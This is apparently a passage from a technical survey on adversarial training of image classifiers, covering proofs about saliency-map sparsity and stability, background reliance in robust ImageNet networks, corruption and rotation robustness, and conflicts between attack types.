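A change in group proportions can exceed any usual perturbation budget. About 1% of the Waterbirds training pictures show a water bird on land. Suppose that 25% of the pictures in a new test set do. The new set only mixes the existing kinds of picture differently, but an attacker who can only move inputs would have to replace the background in many pictures, changing a large number of pixels by a large amount. Sinha and colleagues contrast the Wasserstein distance with f-divergences, which compare how much probability two distributions give to the same points. F-divergences suit shifts that re-weight existing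 data, while a Wasserstein budget also allows inputs that the training data lack. Group DRO addresses re-weighting, since minimising the loss of the worst group is the same as minimising the loss of the worst mixture of groups.

In the two-feature example, the equal split's loss cannot exceed 0.358 within the root-mean-square budget of 0.5. Its loss was 0.51 when the correlation fell to zero, so that shift must lie outside the budget.

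A larger budget does not solve the problem. One way to break the correlation is to replace every x₂ with an independent value, which requires a root-mean-square movement of about 1.06, so a budget of 1.1 covers the shift. With that budget, the weights (0.4, 0.3) have a worst-case loss of 0.84, whereas no core-only model gets below 1.01, the loss from always predicting zero. The larger budget also allows attacks on the core feature that do more harm than breaking the correlation, and training against those attacks still favours splitting the weight between the two features. When the correlation breaks, the (0.4, 0.3) model has an ordinary error of 0.46, compared with 0.01 for the core model (1, 0).

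## Proofs about what adversarial training does to saliency maps

A linear model's input gradient is its weight vector, so the penalty that makes the model spread weight across core and spurious features also shapes its saliency map. A network's gradient varies from image to image, but when the perturbation budget is small, adversarial training penalizes it in nearly the same way.

### The penalty on the input gradient

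A small change δ to a picture changes the loss by about ⟨∇ₓL, δ⟩, where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker picks the δ that makes this product largest. By Hölder's inequality, the largest value is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;L(\theta,x,y)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

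Suppose a made-up image has three pixels, the loss gradient is (3, −1, 0.2) and the attacker's budget is 0.1. An l-infinity attacker moves every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that increases the loss, which raises it by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.42. An l2 attacker moves the pixels in proportion to the gradient and raises the loss by 0.1 × 3.17 = 0.317. An l1 attacker uses the whole budget on the first pixel and raises the loss by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

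Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive this expansion in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* and warn that terms it omits can dominate at realistic budgets. They tested it on CIFAR-10 by training small convolutional networks either on attacked images or with a gradient penalty. The two methods gave almost the same accuracy and vulnerability, which suggests that the approximation is good for networks and budgets like theirs.

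For linear regression the link is exact. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, start from the same worst-case squared error as Moayeri and colleagues and compare the resulting weights with those from Lasso and ridge regression. Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks them but rarely makes any of them zero. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, l-infinity training gave almost the same weights as Lasso, and l2 training resembled ridge regression. At large budgets, l2 training stops resembling ridge regression and sets every weight to zero.

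### Why an l-infinity attack favours sparse gradients

An l-infinity attack penalises the l1 norm of the gradient, which is small when the gradient is concentrated in a few entries. For example, two gradients over 10,000 pixels can both have a Euclidean length of 1 but different l1 norms. If one pixel has the whole gradient, the l1 norm is 1. If all pixels share it equally, each entry is 0.01 and the l1 norm is 100. An l-infinity attack therefore does 100 times as much damage to the even gradient, while an l2 attack harms both equally.

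The two penalties also affect small entries differently. In the three-pixel example, lowering the entry of 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the l1 norm by 0.1, as does lowering the entry of 3 to 2.9. The first change reduces the l2 norm by about 0.005, and the second by about 0.095. The l1 penalty thus pushes an entry down with the same strength until it reaches zero, whereas the l2 penalty pushes more weakly as the entry shrinks.

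Which entries survive depends on how well the features predict the label. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analyse a one-layer classifier whose loss is g(−y⟨w, x⟩), with labels of +1 and −1 and an increasing, convex g. An l-infinity attack turns this loss into

$$g\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1-y\langle w,x\rangle\big)$$

The strength of a feature is the average of y·xᵢ, after the feature is centred so that its averages in the two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign. If a feature is independent of the others given the label, has strength below ε and has a nonzero weight, a training step on average moves its weight towards zero, more strongly the further its strength is below ε. This result applies to single training steps, not to the final weights.

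Strength in this sense does not depend on whether a feature determines the label. If the Waterbirds background is coded as +1 for water and −1 for land, its strength is about 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If a plumage detail has a strength of 0.05 and the budget is 0.1, training pushes the detail's weight towards zero, but the theorem gives no reason for the background's weight to shrink. The saliency map then becomes sparser because it loses a core feature.

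### A theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs max(0, w·x + b). Their labels are 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\hat R(f)+\epsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon(f)+\lambda\,W(\theta)$$

R̂ is the average training loss, and W is the weight decay penalty, half the sum of the squared weights. TV_ε is a form of total variation. It measures how far an attacker can, within the budget, raise the network's output f for a picture labelled 0 or lower it for a picture labelled 1, averaged over the training set and divided by ε. If the loss is the absolute difference between output and label, this objective matches adversarial training with weight decay. For other losses, it is closely related to adversarial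 training, much like TRADES.

The theorem concerns a sequence of ever larger training problems. The number of examples n and the number of neurons m grow without limit, while ε and λ shrink to zero and their ratio λ/ε approaches a positive constant α. The budget must shrink slowly enough that

$$\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{\epsilon\sqrt n}\to0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\epsilon\sqrt m}\to0$$

One permitted choice is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3). With a million examples, the network would have a million neurons and the budget would be 0.01.

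The proof becomes easier to follow after subtracting the lowest achievable expected loss R* and dividing by ε:

$$\frac{\hat R(f)-R^*}{\epsilon}+\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon(f)+\frac{\lambda}{\epsilon}W(\theta)$$

As ε shrinks, any avoidable loss becomes infinitely expensive, so only classifiers with the lowest expected loss remain. The two conditions on the budget keep the errors from finite data and finite width negligible even after the division by ε. The largest change in output per unit of budget, meanwhile, turns into the dual norm of the gradient. With probability 1, some subsequence of the trained networks therefore converges to a classifier that has the lowest expected loss and, among all such classifiers, the smallest value of

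$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_q+\alpha\,[f]$$

Here [f] is the Barron norm, the smallest weight-decay penalty of any infinitely wide network that represents f. For an l-infinity attack, q is 1, so training selects a classifier whose gradients have a small average l1 norm. For a linear classifier, the whole expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which resembles a standard penalty that makes weights sparse.

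Lunk and colleagues illustrate the selection with points in a plane. Both labels are equally likely inside a central square, so many decision boundaries through it are equally accurate. Ordinary training on 1,000 points produced a ragged boundary. Training against l-infinity attacks produced one that ran largely parallel to the axes, where the gradient has a single non-zero entry. Training against l2 attacks also produced a short, simple boundary, but it ran diagonally, so both gradient entries were non-zero.

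The selection matters only if several classifiers tie for the lowest expected loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is strictly convex, and the theorem assumes that every input in the domain has positive probability density. Together, these conditions allow only one best classifier, so the limit is the same whatever norm the attacker uses. Sparse maps in networks trained with cross-entropy must therefore come from the penalty's effect at a fixed budget, which the theorem does not quantify.

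Lunk and colleagues also note that their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, requires weight decay about as strong as the adversarial penalty, and does not apply to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues with its usual losses. They expect similar results for some deeper networks but have not proved them.

Their experiments, which did use cross-entropy, support the predicted difference between norms. They measured sparsity on the Hoyer scale, which is 0 when all entries of the gradient have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero. Rescaling a gradient does not change its score. Two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships scored about 0.12 after ordinary training (with or without weight decay), 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation objective. In a deeper network trained on all of CIFAR-10, larger l-infinity budgets raised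 the score. Training against l2 attacks changed the l1 norm of the gradients too, but the score stayed about the same or fell slightly.

These changes are modest. A rise from 0.12 to 0.20 means the l1 norm fell by about 9% relative to the l2 norm. A shift that small is easy to miss when the gradients shrink a great deal, which may explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the two norms almost exactly proportional across their CIFAR-10 networks and concluded that the choice of norm hardly mattered. Lunk and colleagues also found that few gradient entries in a large ImageNet network were exactly zero after adversarial training, although most were very close to it.

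### Why robust maps resemble the picture

People often call the saliency maps of robust networks readable because the outlines of the object appear in them. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered an earlier explanation for this resemblance. For a linear classifier that outputs the sign of ⟨x, z⟩, the Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary is

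$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|_2}=\|x\|_2\,|\cos\varphi|$$

where φ is the angle between the picture x and the gradient z. The right-hand side is the alignment of the picture with its saliency map. In this model, moving the boundary further from a picture and making the map look more like the picture are the same thing.

In ReLU networks the equality becomes an inequality. Let g be the gradient of the difference between the highest class score and the score of its closest rival, and let β be the part of that difference that comes from the network's bias terms, the constants b in its neurons. Etmann and colleagues prove that

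$$\tilde\rho(x)\;\le\;\frac{|\langle x,g\rangle|}{\|g\|_2}+\frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|_2}$$

where ρ̃ is the distance to the boundary, estimated as though the network were linear around x. If the bias part is small, a robust network must have a well-aligned map. If it is large, the picture can be far from the boundary while the map looks nothing like it.

They tested the relationship on networks made robust with a penalty on the squared gradient, without using attacks in training. On ImageNet, models with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. On handwritten digits, median alignment rose with median robustness at first and then levelled off. Within a single model trained on digits, the more robust images also had better-aligned maps, but within the ImageNet models, robustness and alignment had no visible correlation. The theory explains how the maps look on average but does not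 reliably predict how any one map looks.

Etmann and colleagues caution against equating alignment with interpretability, partly because alignment changes with the way the pixels encode the picture. A more basic difficulty is that a map can align well with a picture while ignoring its subject. Suppose that in a picture of a duck on a lake, the water accounts for 80% of the squared pixel values and the duck for 20%. A map that reproduces only the water has a cosine of √0.8, or 0.89, with the picture, compared with 0.45 for a map that reproduces only the duck. A linear classifier that uses only the water therefore has a better-aligned map than one that uses only the duck, and the picture is twice as far from its decision boundary.

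### Sparse maps can still change abruptly

Explanation stability depends on how quickly the gradient changes, which its size does not determine. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, make this precise for a single-layer model f(x) = H(⟨w, x⟩), where H is a smooth function of one number. Its gradient is H′(⟨w, x⟩)w. Applying the mean value theorem to H′ gives

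$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|_2\;\le\;\sup_s|H''(s)|\;\|w\|_2^2\;\|x'-x\|_2$$

With H fixed, smaller weights increase stability. Halving w halves the largest possible gradient and cuts the bound to a quarter. Bhusal and colleagues derive a similar bound, with an additional term for the slope of H, for Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.

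The bound also depends on the curvature of H, and a function with a small gradient can still have large curvature. Let f(x) = 0.0001 sin(100x), where x is a single number. Its gradient never exceeds 0.01, but its second derivative reaches 1. Between x = 0 and x = 0.0314, the gradient goes from 0.01 to −0.01, although the output is 0 at both points. Software usually rescales a saliency map before displaying it, so a viewer would see a complete reversal.

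A single-layer model cannot show the more troubling kind of instability, in which importance moves from one pixel to another, because all its gradients are multiples of the same w and the relative sizes of the scores never change. Adding one hidden layer makes this instability possible. An example is a model that outputs the larger of its two inputs, max(x₁, x₂), which a few ReLU neurons can compute exactly. It can be compared with a model that outputs the average of the two inputs.

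| | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1.01, 1.00) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Gradient at (1.00, 1.01) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| l1 norm of the gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Largest change in output under an l-infinity attack | ε | ε |

The maximum outputs 1.01 at both inputs and has the sparsest possible map at each, but the map moves entirely from one feature to the other. The map of the average is not sparse at all and never changes. An l-infinity attacker can move either output by exactly ε, so the penalty on the l1 norm is the same for both models. Weight decay penalizes the maximum more, because its corner takes extra weight to build. The Barron norm in the theorem of Lunk and colleagues would therefore be smaller for the average.

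Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, prove a general bound for networks with smoothed ReLU neurons. They take two nearby inputs with the same output and scale the gradient at each to length 1, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. The scaled gradients differ by at most the greatest curvature of the surface of constant output, multiplied by the length of the shortest path between the inputs on that surface. The bound does not depend on the size of the gradient. As the smoothed neurons approach true ReLUs, the guaranteed limit on the curvature goes to infinity, because the surface develops corners like the one in the maximum.

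A result of Chalasani and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. For their one-layer classifiers, ordinary training with a penalty for unstable Integrated Gradients maps is equivalent to l-infinity adversarial training. The penalty takes the worst altered picture, divides the resulting change in the loss among the pixels, and adds up the absolute shares. It does not directly compare the maps of two neighbouring pictures. The total is small whenever the loss changes little, and in a deeper network that can happen while the gradient changes direction. Bhusal and colleagues found that maps from adversarially trained image networks were sparser but changed more relative to the output, so the separation also occurs outside constructed examples.

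### From the form of a map to the evidence behind it

A saliency map can be sparse and stable and still highlight the wrong evidence, as when a classifier recognises a duck by the water around it. In the two-feature example, the shared model has the gradient (0.5, 0.5) for every input, so its map is stable. The map is also faithful, because the model does give half its weight to a spurious feature. A model that used only the spurious feature would have the gradient (0, 1), and its map would be equally stable and as sparse as a map can be.

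The l1, l2 and l-infinity norms in these theorems do not depend on the order of the pixels, so a gradient confined to the bird incurs the same penalty as one with the same values in the water. Only the ordinary loss can favour the bird, and in Waterbirds a model can keep that loss low on most training pictures by using the background. Training against an l-infinity attack may even make the map less sparse, as in the two-feature example with the enlarged spurious feature, where sharing the weight between the two features lowers the l1 norm from 1 to 0.667.

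The proofs therefore support claims about the form of a saliency map: adversarial training produces fewer large entries under l-infinity attacks, and a map that looks more like the picture where the network is nearly linear. A sparse and faithful map that highlights the water is still useful, because it lets a person see that the classifier has learned the wrong thing. Correcting the classifier requires information that the attack does not supply, such as group labels, regions marked by people, or more pictures of water birds on land.

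## Training experiments on adversarial robustness and distribution shift

The proofs imply that the effect of adversarial training on the use of spurious features depends on the attacker's norm. Moayeri and colleagues tested whether this holds for deep image classifiers, using 22 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet and released. The networks are ResNets, a common convolutional design, with 18 or 50 layers. Each size has one ordinary baseline, five versions trained against l2 attacks with budgets from 0.25 to 5, and five trained against l-infinity attacks with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The training recipe was otherwise the same, so adversarial training is the likely cause of any consistent difference between a robust network and its baseline.

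The robust networks are less accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures. The ordinary ResNet50 classifies 75.8% of them correctly, compared with 56.1% for the version trained with the largest l2 budget and 54.5% for the one trained with the largest l-infinity budget. The l2 and l-infinity networks have similar clean accuracy at each of the five steps in budget, which makes it easier to compare the two norms.

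### Six tests of background reliance

Two of the tests measure accuracy under distribution shift. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur to the whole image but leaves each object on its original background. ObjectNet contains household photographs of objects away from their usual backgrounds, and 113 of its classes match ImageNet classes.

Because the robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet to begin with, Moayeri and colleagues compare each network's accuracy on the new pictures with its accuracy on ImageNet. For example, an ordinary network that scored 76% on ImageNet and 38% on the new pictures would keep half its accuracy. A robust network that scored 56% on ImageNet would also keep half if it scored 28% on the new pictures. If it scored 20%, its lower ImageNet accuracy would not fully explain the low score.

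Two other tests add noise to one region of the picture at a time. If noise on a duck lowers a network's accuracy much more than noise on the water around it, the network relies mainly on the duck. One test uses RIVAL10, which outlines objects from 20 ImageNet classes grouped into ten broad ones, so the researchers had to train a new final layer for each network. The other uses Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the core regions of pictures from all 1,000 classes, so the networks needed no changes. Both scores adjust for how much noise affects the network overall.

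The last two tests swap backgrounds. ImageNet-9 sorts pictures into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. For Waterbirds, the researchers kept each network's features fixed, trained a new final layer on the bird pictures, and compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds.

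| Test | Networks trained against l2 attacks | Networks trained against l-infinity attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Keep about the same share of clean accuracy as the baselines | Same |
| ObjectNet | Keep a smaller share | Keep a smaller share |
| RIVAL10 | Rely less on the object as the budget grows | Rely less on the object |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Rely less on the core region as the budget grows | No such decline |
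| ImageNet-9 | Larger background gap in 9 of 10 | Larger background gap in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Larger gap in 10 of 10 | Larger gap in 6 of 10 |

The l2 results agree across all the tests that separate objects from backgrounds. The twenty networks form four series in which only the budget varies, so they are not independent trials. But the gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds grew almost steadily with the budget, as one would expect if the attacks caused them.

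The l-infinity results are mixed. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that spurious features have a smaller scale in Salient ImageNet-1M than in RIVAL10, because with 1,000 classes a slight change to the background is enough to indicate a different class. That would fit their theorem, in which scale matters under l-infinity attacks. But they did not measure the scale, and the models used on RIVAL10 also differ in having a new final layer.

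### How much the lower accuracy explains

Dividing by clean accuracy assumes that weaker and stronger ordinary networks keep the same share of their accuracy under distribution shift, which may be false. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work which concluded that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. If the accuracy of ordinary networks on a hard test set were 1.2 times their ImageNet accuracy, minus 50 points, a network at 76% on ImageNet would keep 54% of its accuracy and one at 56% would keep only 31%, although neither was adversarially trained.

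The background gap has the opposite bias. A network with fewer correct answers can lose fewer of them when the background changes, so its gap tends to be smaller. The larger gaps of nine of the ten l2 networks on ImageNet-9 are therefore stronger evidence than the ObjectNet ratios. As a share of accuracy on same-class backgrounds, the drop was 18.9% for the ResNet50 with an l2 budget of 5 and 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50. The ordinary network still relies considerably on backgrounds, but less than the l2 network does.

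Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy would be a more direct control. The suite contains a pair with nearly equal accuracy, the ordinary ResNet18 (69.8%) and the ResNet50 with an l2 budget of 1 (70.4%), but they differ in size. A better pair would be the same size, and the ordinary network would be trained on less data or for less time so that the accuracies match.

ObjectNet has a further problem as a test of background reliance because it also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects. A network can fail on an upside-down chair without using the background. ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds change only the background, but in Waterbirds the final layer learns from pictures in which the background usually matches the label. If adversarial training on ImageNet has removed fine plumage detail from a network's features, that layer will use the background because little else is available.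 The gap then reflects a loss of core features, which matters just as much to a user but needs a different remedy.

Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on Wide ResNet50, which has twice as many channels, and on five other convolutional designs. The l2 results replicated. On ImageNet-9, the Wide ResNet50 trained with an l2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than its baseline's. Some l-infinity versions had smaller gaps than the baseline, which may partly reflect their lower accuracy.

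All these designs date from the 2010s, and nobody appears to have repeated the suite on newer convolutional networks or on vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) compared networks with 20 to 30 million parameters on Waterbirds and found no significant difference in worst-group accuracy between the best transformer and the best convolutional network. That gives no reason to expect transformers to be immune, but the comparison did not cover adversarial training. *Corner Cases* cites a finding that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method. All twenty robust networks were trained on ImageNet, so the suite cannot show how the effect varies with the data.

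### Spurious cues that withstand attacks

Moayeri and colleagues also ran an experiment in the other direction, varying the strength of a spurious correlation and measuring robust accuracy. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures by raising one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the strongest version, 95% of pictures from the first five classes had a red tint, 95% of those from the other five had a green tint, and the rest had the opposite tint. In the weakest version, the tint was unrelated to the class. They trained ResNet18 networks on these pictures in the ordinary way, then attacked them on test pictures with the same correlation.

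The networks with the stronger cue were more accurate on unaltered pictures. Their advantage was larger under attack, up to four times the advantage on unaltered pictures. An l-infinity attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031 can remove only about an eighth of the tint, so the cue still works after the attack. The researchers got a similar result when they made pictures brighter or darker instead of tinting them.

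They then tested real backgrounds by training networks from the suite on ImageNet-9 images with either same-class or random backgrounds. They attacked each network with the norm and budget used in its original training. The informative, same-class backgrounds raised both clean and robust accuracy, and in nearly all cases they raised robust accuracy more.

These experiments show a weakness in the standard measure of adversarial robustness. When a benchmark attacks pictures from the training distribution, a network can score higher by using any cue that is hard to erase, including a spurious one. The same networks would probably do worse under attack if the test pictures had the opposite tint, just as the shared model in the two-feature example lost its advantage when the correlation disappeared. Measuring robust accuracy separately for each group would show the difference.

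An attacker can manipulate some background cues with small changes to an image. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes networks trained only on altered Waterbirds pictures. Each picture had a small adversarial change towards the wrong class and was labelled as that class. The networks focused heavily on backgrounds, so the changes must have contained usable background evidence. Adversarial training keeps the correct labels, but this result suggests one reason why l-infinity training sometimes reduces reliance on backgrounds.

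### Noise, blur and fog

The steady ImageNet-C ratio depends on which corruptions the test includes. Moayeri and colleagues tested on the noise, blur and digital categories but not on weather, which includes fog. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) had already found that adversarially trained networks are particularly weak against fog.

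They explain the pattern by frequency. A Fourier transform expresses a picture as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. Noise and blur affect the high frequencies more, relative to natural pictures, while fog and contrast changes are concentrated in the low ones.

Yin and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 by several methods and tested them on fifteen corruptions at five severity levels. The last two columns below show each accuracy divided by the network's clean accuracy, which was 96.3% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

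| Corruption | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Share kept, ordinary | Share kept, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 70% | 95% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 59% | 92% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 99% | 100% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 85% | 88% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 93% | 83% |
| Average of all fifteen | 77.3% | 81.0% | 80% | 93% |

Adversarial training raises average accuracy by almost four points but makes the mean corruption error 8% worse. The mean corruption error divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging, so it gives great weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. In fog, for example, adversarial training raises the error from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7.

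Fog is the only one of the fifteen corruptions on which the adversarially trained network keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy than the ordinary network does. Its lower clean accuracy can explain most of its other losses, including the one on contrast. Severe contrast changes may be an exception. Yin and colleagues cite a result by Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training lowered accuracy at the most severe contrast setting from 85.7% to 55.3%.

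To test the explanation, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed size within a chosen frequency band. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one in the lowest band, but the adversarially trained network did far better at high frequencies. Networks trained on images with random Gaussian noise showed the same pattern, so the cause need not be specific to worst-case attacks.

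In another experiment, the researchers trained a network without added noise or attacks, but put a filter in front of it to remove high frequencies from every picture. Accuracy rose to 87.7% on glass blur but fell to 81.9% on fog and 69.2% on reduced contrast. Making a network depend on low frequencies is therefore enough to improve accuracy on blur and reduce it on fog, and adversarial training appears to create this dependence indirectly.

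The frequency account does not predict every result. When the researchers trained a network with random noise that had the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies hold most of the information in natural images.

Resistance to noise and fog do not conflict in general. AutoAugment, which trains on a learned mixture of image transformations, beat ordinary training on fourteen of the fifteen corruptions and reached 96.9% clean accuracy, even without its brightness and contrast transformations. Its training includes no adversarial attacks, so the result does not show whether one network can withstand both attacks and fog.

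Newer benchmarks confirm that an average hides much of this variation. *CTBENCH* (2024) tested networks on corrupted handwritten digits after adversarial training and after certified training, which minimises a guaranteed upper limit on the loss under attack. Certified training improved on ordinary training for every corruption except brightness, where adversarial training also brought no improvement. Adversarial training did better than certified training on stripes but worse on images reduced to their edges. *Generalist++* (2025) compares adversarial training methods by their average accuracy over the CIFAR-10 corruptions, which for ResNet18 ranges from 72.6% to 75.9% among the established methods. These averages don't show whether newer methods have removed the weakness in fog.

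### Rotated pictures

Rotating a picture changes almost every pixel but leaves the object intact, so robustness to small pixel changes offers little protection against rotation. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained networks to be robust to both. The table shows their results for VGG16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The attacker's pixel changes have an l-infinity limit of 8/255, and the rotations are random, up to 180 degrees in either direction.

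| Training | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on rotated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 92.9% | 34.0% |
| Rotated pictures | 0.0% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Attacked pictures | 44.9% | 80.1% | 33.1% |
| Attacked pictures, then rotated ones | 0.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Rotated pictures, then attacked ones | 45.8% | 81.0% | 33.2% |
| Pictures both rotated and attacked | 32.8% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
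| Rotated pictures, then both with rising difficulty | 37.2% | 66.6% | 63.0% |

When models were trained for adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift one after the other, they kept only the kind they were trained for last. Training for both at once produced a compromise between the two, but greatly reduced clean accuracy.

The last row comes from a curriculum that widens the range of rotations and raises the attack budget each time the learning rate falls. It beats simple joint training on all three measures, so the simple procedure caused part of the conflict. The extra stage of training does not explain the whole gain, because a run that started from the same rotation-trained network but used full difficulty throughout scored 35.9% under attack, 60.3% on clean images and 59.0% on rotated ones. The curriculum network still falls well short of the best specialist on each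 goal, and the experiment does not show whether a larger network or more data would close the gap.

Kamath and colleagues also claim that adversarial training alone reduces robustness to rotation. In the table, it lowers accuracy on rotated pictures by less than one point while clean accuracy falls by almost thirteen, so the model keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy. Their claim is based on a different measure, the share of predictions, correct or not, that stay the same when a picture is rotated. That share fell as the attack budget in training grew, on handwritten digits and on two collections of small photographs. The conflict therefore appears in the consistency of predictions but hardly at all in accuracy on rotated pictures.

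The evidence for the opposite effect had to come from smaller attacks, because the ordinary network's accuracy under the full attack was already close to zero. Networks trained on a wider range of rotations resisted these smaller attacks less well, and the average distance from a picture to their decision boundary was shorter. Networks with built-in rotation symmetry behaved the same way, so the conflict does not arise only because an ordinary convolutional network must learn rotations from examples.

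### Conflicts between kinds of attack

Robustness to one type of adversarial attack can also conflict with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, using the two-class problem of Tsipras and colleagues. In that problem, an l-infinity attacker can reverse all the weak features but cannot flip the strong one. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but reversing 10,000 weak features by 0.06 each would require a budget of 600, so the weak features are safe. A classifier must rely on one kind of feature or the other, and they show that no classifier has an average error below 50% across the two attacks.

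The conflict was much milder on CIFAR-10. A network trained against l-infinity attacks reached 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose between l-infinity and l1 attacks for each image. A network trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image reached 61.1% under the same choice of attacks. Without any conflict, the best possible figure would have been 66.2%, the accuracy of an l1-trained network under l1 attacks. So most of the apparent conflict came from leaving one attack out of training, and a gap of only about five percentage points remained when training included both.

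The network trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, which suggests it had enough capacity but failed to generalise. Tramèr and Boneh think it may have memorised more images because it could not find features that withstand both attacks. More data might reduce the remaining conflict, but they did not test this.

They also studied an attacker who rotates a picture by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to three pixels. A network trained on these spatial attacks and on l-infinity attacks reached 65.7% accuracy when the attacker used one type or the other, but 56.0% when the attacker combined weaker versions of the two. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) argues that this combination is still too restrictive, since a real attacker could apply both at full strength.

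Networks trained on handwritten digits against l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together seemed robust to all three, but their accuracy fell to about 50% against attacks that do not use gradients. The first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Small changes to a black pixel therefore had no effect on the output, so the gradient was zero and could not guide an l1 or l2 attack, even though a larger change to the same pixel would have worked. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a network appear to meet two goals when it meets only one. Such a threshold might also explain why adversarial training failed on the brightened digits in *CTBENCH*, where brightening could raise the whole black background above the threshold.

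### Attacking networks trained for the worst group

If adversarial training can lower worst-group accuracy, training for the worst group might also lower robust accuracy. One could test this directly by training a network with group DRO and comparing its accuracy with an ordinary network's under the same attack. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

The closest evidence concerns other methods. Zou and Liu (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, found that existing methods for coping with distribution shift leave networks vulnerable to attack. Ordinary networks are vulnerable too, so this shows only that the methods do not provide adversarial robustness, not that they reduce it. *Generalized but not Robust?* (2022) reports that filtering the training data significantly hurt adversarial robustness on every benchmark. Filtering also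 hurt performance on new kinds of data, so both kinds of robustness declined.

*Like Oil and Water* (2025) considers whether methods that protect small groups conflict with defences against poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Its datasets include Waterbirds. A conflict between the two would not imply that these methods also conflict with adversarial robustness, because poisoning changes the network's training rather than its inputs at test time.

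*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO classified more minority examples correctly but made networks less confident and sometimes less accurate on the majority groups. Lower confidence might mean that images lie closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller adversarial change can flip the label. But halving all of a network's output scores also lowers its confidence without moving the boundary, so finding out would require attacking the networks.

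Results on the tinted CIFAR-10 pictures suggest that the outcome would depend on the test set. A spurious cue raised robust accuracy on those pictures as long as its correlation with the label held. A method that makes a network ignore the cue would lose that advantage on similar pictures, but it could improve robust accuracy in the groups where the cue is misleading.

Regularisation would also complicate the comparison. The large penalty on parameters that Sagawa and colleagues used with group DRO can make the output less sensitive to small input changes, so it might change robust accuracy even without the worst-group loss. A fair test would apply the same penalty to the ordinarily trained network and report accuracy under attack for all four groups of birds.

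## Training experiments on adversarial robustness and explanations

Adversarial training can make a saliency map sparser without making it more stable. Bhusal and colleagues, whose curvature bound allows for this, also looked for the effect in trained networks. They trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easily recognised ImageNet classes). On each dataset they compared ordinary training, adversarial training against l-infinity attacks, and the same adversarial training with a smoothing block inside the network.

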